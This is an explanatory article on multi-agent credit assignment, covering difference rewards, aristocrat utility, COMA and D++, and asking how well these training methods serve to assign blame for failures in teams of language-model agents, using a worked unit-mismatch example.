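# Using multi-agent credit assignment to blame agents for team failures

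## Shared rewards, credit, and what it means to blame an agent

Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a team contributed to the team's result. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (called an agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that led to higher rewards. A single agent's reward is feedback on its own actions, but when several agents share one reward, an agent can do its part well and still receive a low reward because a teammate made a mistake.

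Researchers developed methods for splitting a shared reward among agents while training teams for tasks like network routing, vehicle coordination and combat in the video game StarCraft. Companies now build teams of large language models, and these teams fail often enough that finding the agent at fault has become a research topic. The older methods are an obvious candidate for this task, but researchers designed them to help agents learn, while a developer with a broken system wants to know which agent caused the failure, or at least where to start fixing it.

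### One reward for several agents

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the standard model, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, every agent gets its own partial view of the situation (its observation) and picks an action based on what it has seen so far. The agents' actions together form the joint action, which changes the situation. Each agent then gets a new observation, and every agent receives the same team reward, a single number.

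An agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given the agent's history. The agents choose separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

Teams are often scored with a single shared reward because nobody knows how to write a better one. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) note in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a separate reward for each agent can be hard to define in tasks where a shared reward is trivial to define. For example, it is easy to count the parcels a fleet delivered, but much harder to score a van that waited at a junction so that three others could pass. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) also observe in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to sacrifice for the greater good.

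Three more terms come up constantly. The value of a joint action, written Q, is the total reward the team can expect if it takes that joint action now and follows its policies afterwards. The value of the situation, V, is the same expectation before anyone has chosen, so it averages over everything the policies might do. The advantage is the difference:

A = Q − V

A positive advantage means the team's choice was better than its usual choice at that point. As they stand, all three quantities describe the team rather than any one agent.

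### The credit assignment problem

Training on these numbers can penalize an agent for a teammate's mistake. In a policy-gradient method, the training program runs the team, records the actions, and raises or lowers the probability of each one in proportion to a score for how things went. If the score is the team's advantage, every agent gets the same score. Suppose one agent picks its best available action while another, still exploring, picks a bad one, and the score comes out negative. The program then makes the first agent's good action less likely. Foerster and colleagues note that teammates' exploration makes each agent's learning signal very noisy, particularly in large teams.

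The noise does cancel over enough runs, because the good action meets good and bad choices by the teammate in their usual proportions and its average score comes out right. But this can take many runs. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng proved that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn from a global reward alone need a number of real-world examples that grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by about a hundred and the second by about three.

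Credit assignment, the problem of attributing a system's success to its components, is older than multi-agent learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the field's challenges, traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and says the naive answer, splitting the reward equally, seldom makes sense. In 2003, *All learning is local*, by Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, listed credit assignment among the things that "persistently plague" the design of learning algorithms for large multi-agent games.

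*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) distinguishes two versions of credit assignment. Temporal credit assignment means working out which of an agent's past actions led to the present reward, as when a chess player looks back over forty moves for the one that lost the game. Multi-agent credit assignment means working out which agent's action led to the reward. A team that works through many steps faces both problems at once.

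An undivided reward can also cause what researchers call the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments mostly get in its way and lower the shared score, so the second agent learns to do little. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, warn of a similar problem in teams of language models, where a shared final reward can encourage free-riding.

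In this literature, credit means a number given to one agent during training that expresses how much its action helped or hurt the team reward. Three families of methods produce it. Difference rewards compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a fixed default action. Counterfactual baselines compare the agent's action with its own usual behaviour. Value decomposition learns the team's value as a combination of one function per agent. These methods need extra assumptions because many divisions of the credit fit the same shared reward. *COSAC* (2026), which proposes a credit method for agents that act in a fixed order, calls the problem underdetermined for this reason.

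### A team made of language models

In a deployed team, each agent is a language model that has a role assigned in its prompt, tools such as web search or a database, and a way to pass text to the other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical team. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan to memory, and creates several subagents with separate assignments. The subagents search in parallel and send back their findings. The lead agent then decides whether more research is needed. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims to their sources.

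The agents learn about each other's work mainly through messages, which leave out information. In early versions, the lead agent could send an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Sometimes developers shorten messages on purpose. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a design in which one agent reads a customer's full order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This helps the main agent stay focused, but it doesn't see anything the summary omits.

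The older terms can be extended to cover all this. Amato reports a formulation in which an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is the complete response it writes, and all the agents share one reward. A run's trace records every message, tool result and routing decision. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the trace as a graph of events, because the work branches and merges and the number of agents can depend on what the lead agent decides.

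Classical credit assignment methods are harder to apply to language models than to video games. In a video game, a unit repeats a small set of actions thousands of times, so a training program can learn what each is worth. A language model may never give the same response twice. The main criticism of the classical methods in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) is that they assume compact, repeated actions and frequent numerical rewards. Zhang also argues informally, without giving a rate, that when one final reward covers every decision in a trace, the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as the trace grows. This is the same problem as the noisy teammate, with more sources of noise.

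Amato cites a 2025 analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and the way the systems were organised caused the largest share of failures, more than the models themselves. The percentages are dated, since models have improved a great deal. The finding about organisation matters more for assigning blame, because it means the fault may not lie in any agent.

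### Training a team and diagnosing a failure

A blame score is a number meant to express how far one agent, step or component accounts for a failure that has occurred. It is used for diagnosis, which means working out why a particular run failed and what somebody should repair. Training, by contrast, is concerned with how an agent should change its behaviour on average, over many runs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers test a team on a benchmark, work out by hand which component caused the failures, change it, and test again. The diagnosis takes labour and expertise, and the paper proposes automating it, a task it calls failure attribution.

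The first difference from training is the number of runs. A credit signal can be badly wrong on any one run and still train the agent well, because the errors average out over thousands of updates. A developer looking at one failed run cannot average out the errors this way, and running the team again may not reproduce the failure. Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts.

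During training, credit is used to update the agents' policies. A deployed team's models are usually frozen, so the repair is likely to be a new prompt, a clearer tool description or a different message format. Anthropic reports that prompt engineering was its main way of improving how its agents worked together. A negative advantage for an agent's action doesn't show which of these to edit.

Training also tends to happen in a simulator, where the program has access to the full state and can try things again. Someone diagnosing a failure often has only a log, which records only the path the team took. Zhang applies this to a lead agent's decision whether to create a subagent. If the agent created one, the log doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so logs alone cannot identify the effect of the decision unless they cover both choices from the same starting point or someone adds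 strong assumptions. In some systems, rerunning a stored run with one message changed gets around this problem, though this has drawbacks.

Finally, a training program takes its reward as given, but people judging a real outcome may disagree about whether it was a failure. Anthropic notes that research answers are free-form text and rarely have a single correct version, so it had a language model grade them against a rubric. Agreeing on which agent is responsible is even harder. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the responsible agent and step in failure logs from 127 language-model teams. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the task and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They disagreed on some of the uncertain labels until they discussed them.

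Some of that disagreement comes from the definition of blame. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Several mistakes in one run can pass this test, so they pick the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does the same. *DCFA* (2026), another method for failure attribution, looks for the decisive error because it is the most actionable point for repair, which is a good reason but concerns usefulness rather than blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, instead picks the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure.

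Different agents can be to blame under these definitions. Suppose a search agent copies down a wrong date at step 3, and a checking agent, the last one able to catch the error, approves it at step 9. Correcting step 3 would have saved the run, so the search agent is to blame under the first definition. Failure became inevitable only at step 9, so the checking agent is to blame under the second. A developer might sensibly fix either agent.

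The two questions are connected, since a diagnosis can feed back into training. Even then, Yang and colleagues propose separate procedures for successful and failed runs. After a success, their method divides the score among the agents according to what each contributed. After a failure, it looks for the first error, penalises harmful steps and rewards later attempts to repair the damage. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

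### A unit mismatch between two agents

A team of two agents, a writer and a calculator, is enough to compare the methods. The writer sends the calculator a length in metric or imperial units without stating which. The calculator assumes one of the two systems and computes with it. If its assumption matches the writer's units, the answer is right and the team reward is 1; otherwise the reward is 0.

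If a beam is 3 metres (about 9.84 feet) long, the writer sends either "3" or "9.84". A calculator that receives "3" and assumes feet will design for a beam about 91 centimetres long.

The writer uses metric 90% of the time and imperial 10%. The calculator assumes metric 20% of the time and imperial 80%, regardless of the number it receives, so the choices are independent and the probability of each joint action is the product of the two choices' probabilities.

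| | Calculator assumes metric (20%) | Calculator assumes imperial (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer uses metric (90%)** | reward 1, in 18% of runs | reward 0, in 72% of runs |
| **Writer uses imperial (10%)** | reward 0, in 2% of runs | reward 1, in 8% of runs |

In the failed run, the writer used metric and the calculator assumed imperial (the top right cell), which is this team's most common joint action. The probabilities in the two winning cells add up to a 26% success rate, so the value of the situation before anyone acts is 0.26. The joint action in the failed run was worth 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.26 = −0.26. A training program that used the team's advantage would give the writer and the calculator −0.26 each.

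The table has two winning outcomes, and both give the same reward. Metric is no more correct than imperial, and each agent's choice would have worked if the other agent had chosen differently. The trace of the failed run contains a "3" without a unit from the writer and a calculation in feet. It doesn't show the 90% or the 20%, so a developer could learn them only by watching the team on other runs.

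## Difference rewards: replacing one agent's action with a default

The team's advantage was −0.26 for both the writer and the calculator. A difference reward is computed separately for each agent. It is the team reward minus what that reward would have been if the agent had taken a fixed default action and the others' actions had stayed the same.

The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on systems such as communication networks and satellite constellations, where no central controller can direct all the parts. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they assumed that each part runs its own learning algorithm and looked for a reward for each part that would make the whole system do well when every part pursues its own reward.

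### The wonderful life utility

In today's notation, the difference reward of agent i is

D_i = R(a) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by c_i)

where R is the team reward, a is the joint action and c_i is the agent's default action.

Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. They take the full record of what the system did and set the agent's part of it to a fixed value, usually zero, which they call clamping. They then subtract the edited record's score from the original record's score.

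Clamping edits the record without recomputing how the rest of the system would have reacted. Wolpert and Tumer saw this as a strength because the designer needs only the record and the scoring function, not an understanding of the system's dynamics. But the edited record may describe something that could never happen.

### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer wanted an agent's reward to have two properties. One is factoredness, which means that a change in the agent's action raises its reward exactly when it raises the team reward, provided the other agents' actions stay the same.

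Difference rewards have this property because the default term cancels. Suppose agent i compares action x with action y while the others hold still:

D_i(x) − D_i(y) = [R(x, others) − R(c_i, others)] − [R(y, others) − R(c_i, others)] = R(x, others) − R(y, others)

The two difference rewards differ by the same amount as the two team rewards, whatever the default is. The proof requires only that the subtracted term not depend on what agent i did.

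The team reward, given to every agent, is also trivially factored, but it does badly on the second property, learnability, because of the noise from teammates. Learnability is how much an agent's reward changes when the agent changes its own action, divided by how much it changes when the others change theirs.

The two aims can conflict. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, the team reward is the product of two numbers, one from each agent. A reward that depended only on the first agent's number would have no noise, but it would push that agent in the wrong direction whenever the second agent's number had the wrong sign.

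In the same example, suppose the first agent picks 10 and the second picks 3, so the team reward is 30. If the second agent moves to 4, the team reward rises to 40. With a default of 0, the first agent's difference reward also rises from 30 to 40. With a default of 9, it rises from 30 − 27 = 3 to 40 − 36 = 4, so the second agent's move adds a tenth as much noise. Under either default, the first agent gains 3 by raising its own number from 10 to 11 with the second still at 3.

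So the default affects how much noise reaches the agent but not how its actions rank. Wolpert and Tumer noted that a designer should choose the clamped value that makes the reward easiest to learn from, although they used zero for simplicity. Ease of learning is a sensible criterion for training, but it has nothing to do with who is responsible for an outcome.

### A bar with 168 customers

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on a variant of the El Farol bar problem, economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about when to visit a bar that is only fun when it is neither empty nor packed. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights. A night with y customers is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the team, and this value is highest at six customers. There are four times as many agents as it takes to put six on every night, so the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining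 night.

They compared three rewards, using the same simple learning algorithm for each:

- the team reward, summed over all seven nights;
- an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended;
- the wonderful life reward, with staying at home as the default.

Under the formula, a seventh customer joining a night with six lowers the night's value from about 2.21 to 2.18. An equal share still gives the newcomer 0.31, while the wonderful life reward gives −0.03, the newcomer's actual effect on the night's value.

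In averages over 50 runs, the equal-share teams did badly and got worse as they learned, because each agent kept joining nights that were already crowded. The other two rewards both led to the best arrangement, but the shared reward was much slower. When all nights counted equally, teams on the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as teams on the wonderful life reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful life teams.

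The agents on the overcrowded night have difference rewards of almost exactly zero. They contribute nothing, but this does not mean they did poor work. They have no better night to go to, since moving to any other would make it too full.

A second experiment deliberately broke the condition in the proof. Some agents were leaders, each with two followers who had to attend on the night the leader chose. Suppose there are two nights, and the team gets 1 if a leader and its followers all attend on night 1 and 0 if they all attend on night 0. The scoring table also gives a value, say 2, to the impossible case where the leader attends on night 0 and its followers on night 1. If the clamp moves only the leader to night 0, the leader earns 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing the better night and 0 − 0 = 0 for choosing the worse one, so it learns to choose the worse night.

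Replacing only the leader's action is a problem because the subtracted term keeps the followers' attendance, which depends on what the leader did. Wolpert and Tumer instead clamped everything that the agent's action influences, which they call its effect set. When the scoring table was built to be as misleading as possible, teams with randomly guessed effect sets started badly and got worse. At week 500, a program began correcting the sets based on which agents' attendance moved together, and the teams then reached the best possible score. Editing one message in a stored trace of a language-model team while leaving the later messages unchanged carries the same risk, because the later messages may depend on the edited one.

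### Finding the missing outcome

The first term of a difference reward is the reward the team actually received. The second is the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. Because that situation never occurred, the second term has to be computed or estimated.

In the bar problem, a formula is enough to compute the difference reward. The value of the other six nights is the same in both terms and cancels, so an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same shortcut for 100 agents spread over six sections of a beach, and difference rewards were among the best-performing methods.

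When no formula gives the team's result under the default action, a simulator can run that case instead. Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007, with one extra simulation per agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator in which eight agents (four hand crews, two dozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without the water or fireline the agent placed. The replay uses the same random draws for the fire's spread, so that any difference between the two runs isn't due to chance.

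Moghaddasi trained teams with the same learning algorithm and changed only the reward. The final burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs that shared a random seed. They also did better than a local reward that counted the cells each agent treated next to the fire, so giving each agent its own feedback doesn't explain the whole gain. The evidence comes from one author's experiments in one simulator, although the advantage held after two changes to the simulator's rules.

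This benchmark also shows a weakness in the measure. If two agents treat the same cell in the same way, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero, even though the cell might well have burned if neither had been there.

When there is no formula or simulator, a program can learn to predict the team reward. Colby and colleagues had each agent learn its own estimate. Later, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, 2020) trained one central network to predict the reward from the situation and the joint action, and used it to fill in the second term of the difference reward.

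Castellini and colleagues prove that subtracting such a network's estimate leaves the average training update unchanged even when the estimate is wrong, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent chose. But a wrong estimate does distort a blame score for a single run. If the network overestimates the missing outcome by 0.3, the agent's score is 0.3 too low.

### Choosing the default

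Castellini and colleagues warn that choosing the default can be problematic. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) note in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that the only formal requirement is for the default to be independent of the action the agent selected, which leaves the designer several options.

The most common default is a null action, which means doing nothing, such as staying home from the bar. In the wildfire simulator, the default removes only what the agent placed and leaves its movement unchanged, so a crew that spends a step driving towards the fire gets no reward for that step. It gets credit for the journey only through the rewards of later steps.

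Another option is to leave the agent out. Li and colleagues do this with two language models, a "thinker" that writes reasoning for a "solver". They compute the thinker's credit by having the solver answer the question alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that a designer can remove agents one at a time in air traffic management, but that this may not be possible in general.

If actions are quantities, a designer can also use an average action as the default, such as a vehicle's usual speed. This makes less sense for choices like metric or imperial units, which have no midpoint. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids this problem by averaging the rewards of the agent's possible actions instead of the actions themselves.

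The default can also be a working substitute. *AEL* (2026) describes a language-model agent with modules for planning, tools and memory. It includes a credit method that swaps one module for its default version and measures the change in the outcome.

The choice of default can determine whether an agent gets credit or blame for the same work. Suppose a search agent finds 6 of the 10 documents that a team needs, and the team reward is the fraction found. The agent's difference reward is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 if the default is no search agent, but 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 if the default is an ordinary search tool that would have found 8. Both numbers are correct, but the first is useful for deciding whether the team needs a search agent at all, and the second for deciding whether to replace this one.

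### When several agents must act together

Difference rewards work best when each agent's action has some effect by itself. They fail in tightly coupled tasks, where the team earns nothing until several agents do the right thing at the same time.

The standard example is a group of rovers exploring Mars. Suppose a site is worth 12, but only if three rovers observe it together. A rover that reaches the site alone has a difference reward of 0 − 0 = 0, the same as a rover in empty desert. The reward gives it no incentive to stay, and three rovers are unlikely to reach the site together by chance.

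Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, changed the counterfactual to deal with this. Their method adds imaginary copies of the agent instead of removing it, and divides the gain by the number of copies n:

D++_i(n) = [R(with n more copies of agent i) − R] / n

For the rover waiting alone, one copy still gives 0. Two copies complete the group, and the score becomes 12 / 2 = 6, so the rover is rewarded for being in the right place before its teammates arrive. The method tries more copies until the score is no longer zero. It also computes the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is higher, because once three real rovers are at the site, more copies add nothing, but removing one would lose the full 12.

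In simulations with 12 robots and 10 sites that needed three or six observers each, Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that D++ outperformed both the team reward and ordinary difference rewards. Copies are less useful when agents have different abilities. If a site needs one rover of each of three types, three identical rovers can't observe it. Dixit and colleagues had agents learn which types of partner to imagine, and in their rover simulation this did more than 40% better than picking types at random. Copies wouldn't help the unit-mismatch team, because a second writer can't do the calculator's job.

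D++ also loses factoredness. It subtracts the actual team reward, which depends on the agent's action, so the cancellation in the proof no longer works. A rover waiting alone at the site worth 12 scores 6. If it could instead complete a group at a site worth 5, it would score 5, so it scores higher by waiting even though going would raise the team reward from 0 to 5. This may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to get the rovers to discover the valuable site at all.

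Tight coupling is a more serious problem for blame. Suppose three rovers were supposed to visit the site and none of them did. Sending any one of them would have left the team reward at zero, so each has a difference reward of zero even if the default is "go to the site". None of the rovers gets any blame, though any observer would blame all three. D++ can't help either, because the copies it adds of a rover would also be in the wrong place.

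### The verdict on the unit mismatch

In the failed run, the writer used metric units, the calculator assumed imperial, and the team reward was 0. If metric is the default for both agents, replacing the writer's choice changes nothing, so the writer's difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0. Replacing the calculator's choice makes the units match and raises the team reward to 1, so the calculator's difference reward is 0 − 1 = −1. If imperial is the default, the two scores swap.

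Nothing requires the two agents to have the same default, so there are four combinations, and each gives a different verdict:

| Writer's default | Calculator's default | Writer's score | Calculator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| metric | metric | 0 | −1 |
| imperial | imperial | −1 | 0 |
| imperial | metric | −1 | −1 |
| metric | imperial | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out either agent also gives that agent a score of 0, assuming the team needs both a writer and a calculator to produce a right answer.

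All of these defaults satisfy the rule that a default must not depend on the agent's choice, and all of them give factored rewards. Whichever row of the table applies, the writer would have scored 1 more by using imperial, given that the calculator assumed imperial. The calculator would also have scored 1 more by assuming metric. Either change helps if the other agent doesn't change, but if both change at once, the writer sends imperial, the calculator assumes metric, and the team fails again.

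Comparing the two agents is a different matter. Both scores start from the same team reward, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

D_writer − D_calculator = R(calculator's action replaced) − R(writer's action replaced)

Comparing two agents' difference rewards leaves only the two imagined outcomes, both of which depend on the defaults. A developer looking for the agent at fault wants to compare scores between agents, but factoredness guarantees only that an agent's difference rewards rank its own actions correctly.

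A developer might have a good reason to prefer one row of the table. If the team's documentation said that all lengths are in metric, metric would be the natural default for both agents, and most people would agree with the resulting −1 for the calculator. But the developer could then tell from the documentation that the calculator was at fault, without computing a score.

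## Counterfactual baselines: comparing an agent with its own usual behaviour

The four verdicts on the unit mismatch disagreed because a designer had to choose the default actions. Counterfactual baselines remove that choice by comparing an agent's action with what that agent usually does in the same situation.

### Aristocrat utility

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer looked for the best term to subtract from the team reward. Any term that ignores the agent's own action keeps the reward factored, so they asked which of these terms lets through the least noise from the other agents. Under mild approximations, the answer is the average team reward over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each thing:

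AU_i = R(a) − Σ_x π_i(x) · R(a with agent i's action replaced by x)

Here π_i(x) is the probability that agent i takes action x, and the other agents' actions stay fixed. Wolpert and Tumer called this the aristocrat utility because it measures how much better or worse an agent's action is than its average one.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested the aristocrat utility on a team of 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include its faulty measuring device in a group, and the goal was for the group's errors to cancel out. Agents that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple greedy search, while agents that learned from the team reward did poorly. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility beat the greedy search by a factor of up to twenty.

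But this reward depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as it learns. The agents in these early experiments were value-based learners, which kept a running estimate of the reward from each action and favoured the action with the highest estimate. Once such an agent starts learning from its aristocrat utility, its behaviour changes and the reward no longer matches it. Wolpert and Tumer called this the self-consistency problem.

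Suppose an agent has three actions worth 0, 1 and 2 to the team. Early on it nearly always picks the action worth 0, so its average is about 0 and the action worth 1 scores about 1. Later it nearly always picks the action worth 2, so its average is about 2 and that action scores about 0. If the agent compares the two stored scores, it will switch to the worse action.

Wolpert and Tumer got around this in a version of the bar problem by always replacing a customer's move with the same "average" move, as if a seventh of the customer attended every night. Teams with this reward quickly reached the best possible arrangement, and teams whose default was staying at home did nearly as well. But the fixed average assumes that customers choose each night equally often, which stops being true once they start learning.

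### How COMA computes an agent's advantage

Foerster and colleagues returned to the idea in 2017 with counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. They wanted to train teams in StarCraft, where a program can't easily restore the game to an earlier state and try another action, so they couldn't run the extra simulations that difference rewards need. Instead, they used a critic, a learned model that predicts the value of an action.

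COMA's critic is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the value of the joint action a in situation s. The critic is centralised, meaning that it takes the full situation and every agent's action as input. Only the training program uses it. When the team plays, each agent acts on its own observations.

After every step, the program computes an advantage for each agent:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_x π_i(x) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by x)

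The subtracted sum is the counterfactual baseline, the team's expected outcome if agent i redrew its action from its own policy while the other agents kept their actions. The formula is the aristocrat utility with predicted values in place of rewards.

Suppose a marine attacks 60% of the time, moves 30% and stops 10%. Given what the other marines are doing, the critic values these actions at 5, 3 and 1. The baseline is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4, so attacking scores 1, moving scores −1 and stopping scores −3. If a second marine makes a mistake that lowers all three values by 2, the baseline also falls by 2 and the first marine's scores stay the same.

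COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent in question. If each agent has ten actions, a single pass through the network gives all ten values that the baseline needs, and the program can process all the agents in one batch. A naive critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000 outputs for five such agents.

### Why the baseline adds nothing to the average update

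COMA avoids the self-consistency problem because a policy-gradient method uses each score once, to adjust the current policy, and doesn't store it for later comparison. Foerster and colleagues proved that the baseline doesn't change the average adjustment.

The update for agent i is its score multiplied by ∇log π_i(x), the direction that makes the action x more likely. Take a particular situation and particular actions by the teammates, and call the baseline b. The value of b is the same whichever action agent i draws, so its average contribution is

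Σ_x π_i(x) · ∇log π_i(x) · b = b · Σ_x ∇π_i(x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π · ∇log π = ∇π. The rest follows because an agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

We can check this with the writer in the unit-mismatch team, which uses metric 90% of the time. Suppose training adjusts only the writer's log-odds of using metric. The slope of the log-probability of its choice is 0.1 when it uses metric and −0.9 when it uses imperial. On average, a baseline of b therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × b − 0.1 × 0.9 × b to the update, which is zero for any b.

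Subtracting a baseline changes how much the updates vary from run to run, which is the reason for using one. With an exact critic, COMA makes the same average update as training on the raw value Q, and under standard assumptions it converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

### The StarCraft results

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles between equal armies, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They restricted each unit's view to its firing range, which cut a hand-written strategy's win rate in five-marine battles from 98% to 66%.

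The most informative comparison is with a variant called central-QV, which had the same central critic but subtracted the value of the situation, V, so every agent received the team's advantage. Foerster and colleagues ran 35 trials of each method on each map. The table gives the mean percentage of battles won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Map | COMA | Central-QV |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 |
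| 5 marines | 81 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 ± 5 | 39 ± 5 |

COMA won more often on all four maps, but the gains were 4 to 10 points and the intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths. This is weaker evidence than Foerster and colleagues suggested when they took the results as a strong sign that the counterfactual baseline is crucial. Replacing the separate critic for each agent with the central one gained 13 to 27 points, so most of the improvement came from the critic. On the map with dragoons and zealots, the hand-written strategy won 63% of games, well above COMA's average.

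### Later benchmarks and the noise that remains

COMA did badly on later StarCraft benchmarks. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a standard set of battles and reported that QMIX, a value-decomposition method, learned faster than COMA and performed better by the end of training.

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated something close to the central-QV comparison on 11 StarCraft tasks. They put every method into the same training framework and aimed to change only how it computed the advantage. MAPPO, which gives each agent the team's advantage, won between 40% and 99.5% of battles, while COMA won between 0% and 7%. COMA still won less than 1% on the two tasks where they gave its baseline a more powerful critic.

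Zhao and Xie mention one explanation from earlier work, that COMA's agents settle for mediocre actions. This is a known problem in cooperative games. An action that works only if a teammate cooperates looks bad while the teammate is still experimenting, so agents prefer a safer one.

The individual baseline can still be useful when combined with others. Zhao and Xie's own method, MACA, averages three baselines, which respectively redraw the agent's own action, everyone's actions, and the actions of a group of closely linked agents. Its win rates on the two tasks were 87% and 76%, and they fell to 78% and 62% when the individual baseline was removed.

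Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that, without a baseline, the extra noise a central critic adds to the updates can grow in proportion to the number of agents. COMA's baseline removes that dependence but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration, which can be very large when, for example, one agent can undo its teammates' errors with a single action. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest possible variance, which gives more weight to actions the agent rarely takes, and found that adding it improved both COMA and a version of MAPPO.

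### Differencing the reward instead of the critic

Castellini and colleagues thought the critic was the weak point. A critic that predicts long-run value learns partly from its own later predictions, which keep changing during training. Their reward network, mentioned earlier, predicts the immediate reward, so it has a fixed target, the reward the team received. Their method computes the aristocrat utility from the reward at each step and adds up the results over the rest of the run.

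Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on two small grid worlds, one where rovers spread out over landmarks and one where predators chase a randomly moving prey. Their method learned good policies at every team size when it could use the true reward function. With a learned reward network, it did better than COMA in both tasks but struggled with larger teams of rovers. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently.

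They also measured how well each network predicted the values of randomly sampled situations and actions, including ones the trained agents seldom met. COMA's critic made larger errors, overestimating values in the rover task and underestimating them in the chase. These errors matter because a counterfactual baseline needs a value for every action the agent could have taken, and the critic has few examples of the rare ones. Developers of language-model teams can sometimes avoid the problem by running the alternative actions instead of predicting their values.

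The proof that this method leaves the average update unchanged holds only for the reward at the current step. The sum also includes later steps, and the agent's current action can affect the situations the team meets then, so the subtracted terms are not fully independent of that action. Difference rewards had the same kind of trouble with the leaders and followers in the bar problem.

### Training does not fix the level of the score

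The proof for COMA requires only that the baseline b doesn't depend on agent i's own action. Kuba and colleagues define a baseline as any function of the situation and the other agents' actions. A designer can therefore choose from infinitely many baselines, all of which train the agent in the same direction on average.

If the writer in the failed run had chosen again, it would have used imperial 10% of the time, and the units would have matched, so its baseline is 0.1 and its score is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The calculator would have assumed metric 20% of the time, so its baseline is 0.2 and its score is −0.2. The table compares these scores with three other verdicts on the same run.

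| What the training program subtracts | Writer's score | Calculator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The outcome under a metric default | 0 | −1 |
| The team's usual result (0.26) | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| The agent's own usual result (COMA) | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In every row, the average update is −0.054 to the writer's log-odds of using metric and +0.128 to the calculator's log-odds of assuming metric. Subtracting 5 from all the writer's scores would give the writer −5 for this run and still leave its average update at −0.054. For training, these scores differ only in their noise, but someone reading them as blame would reach very different conclusions.

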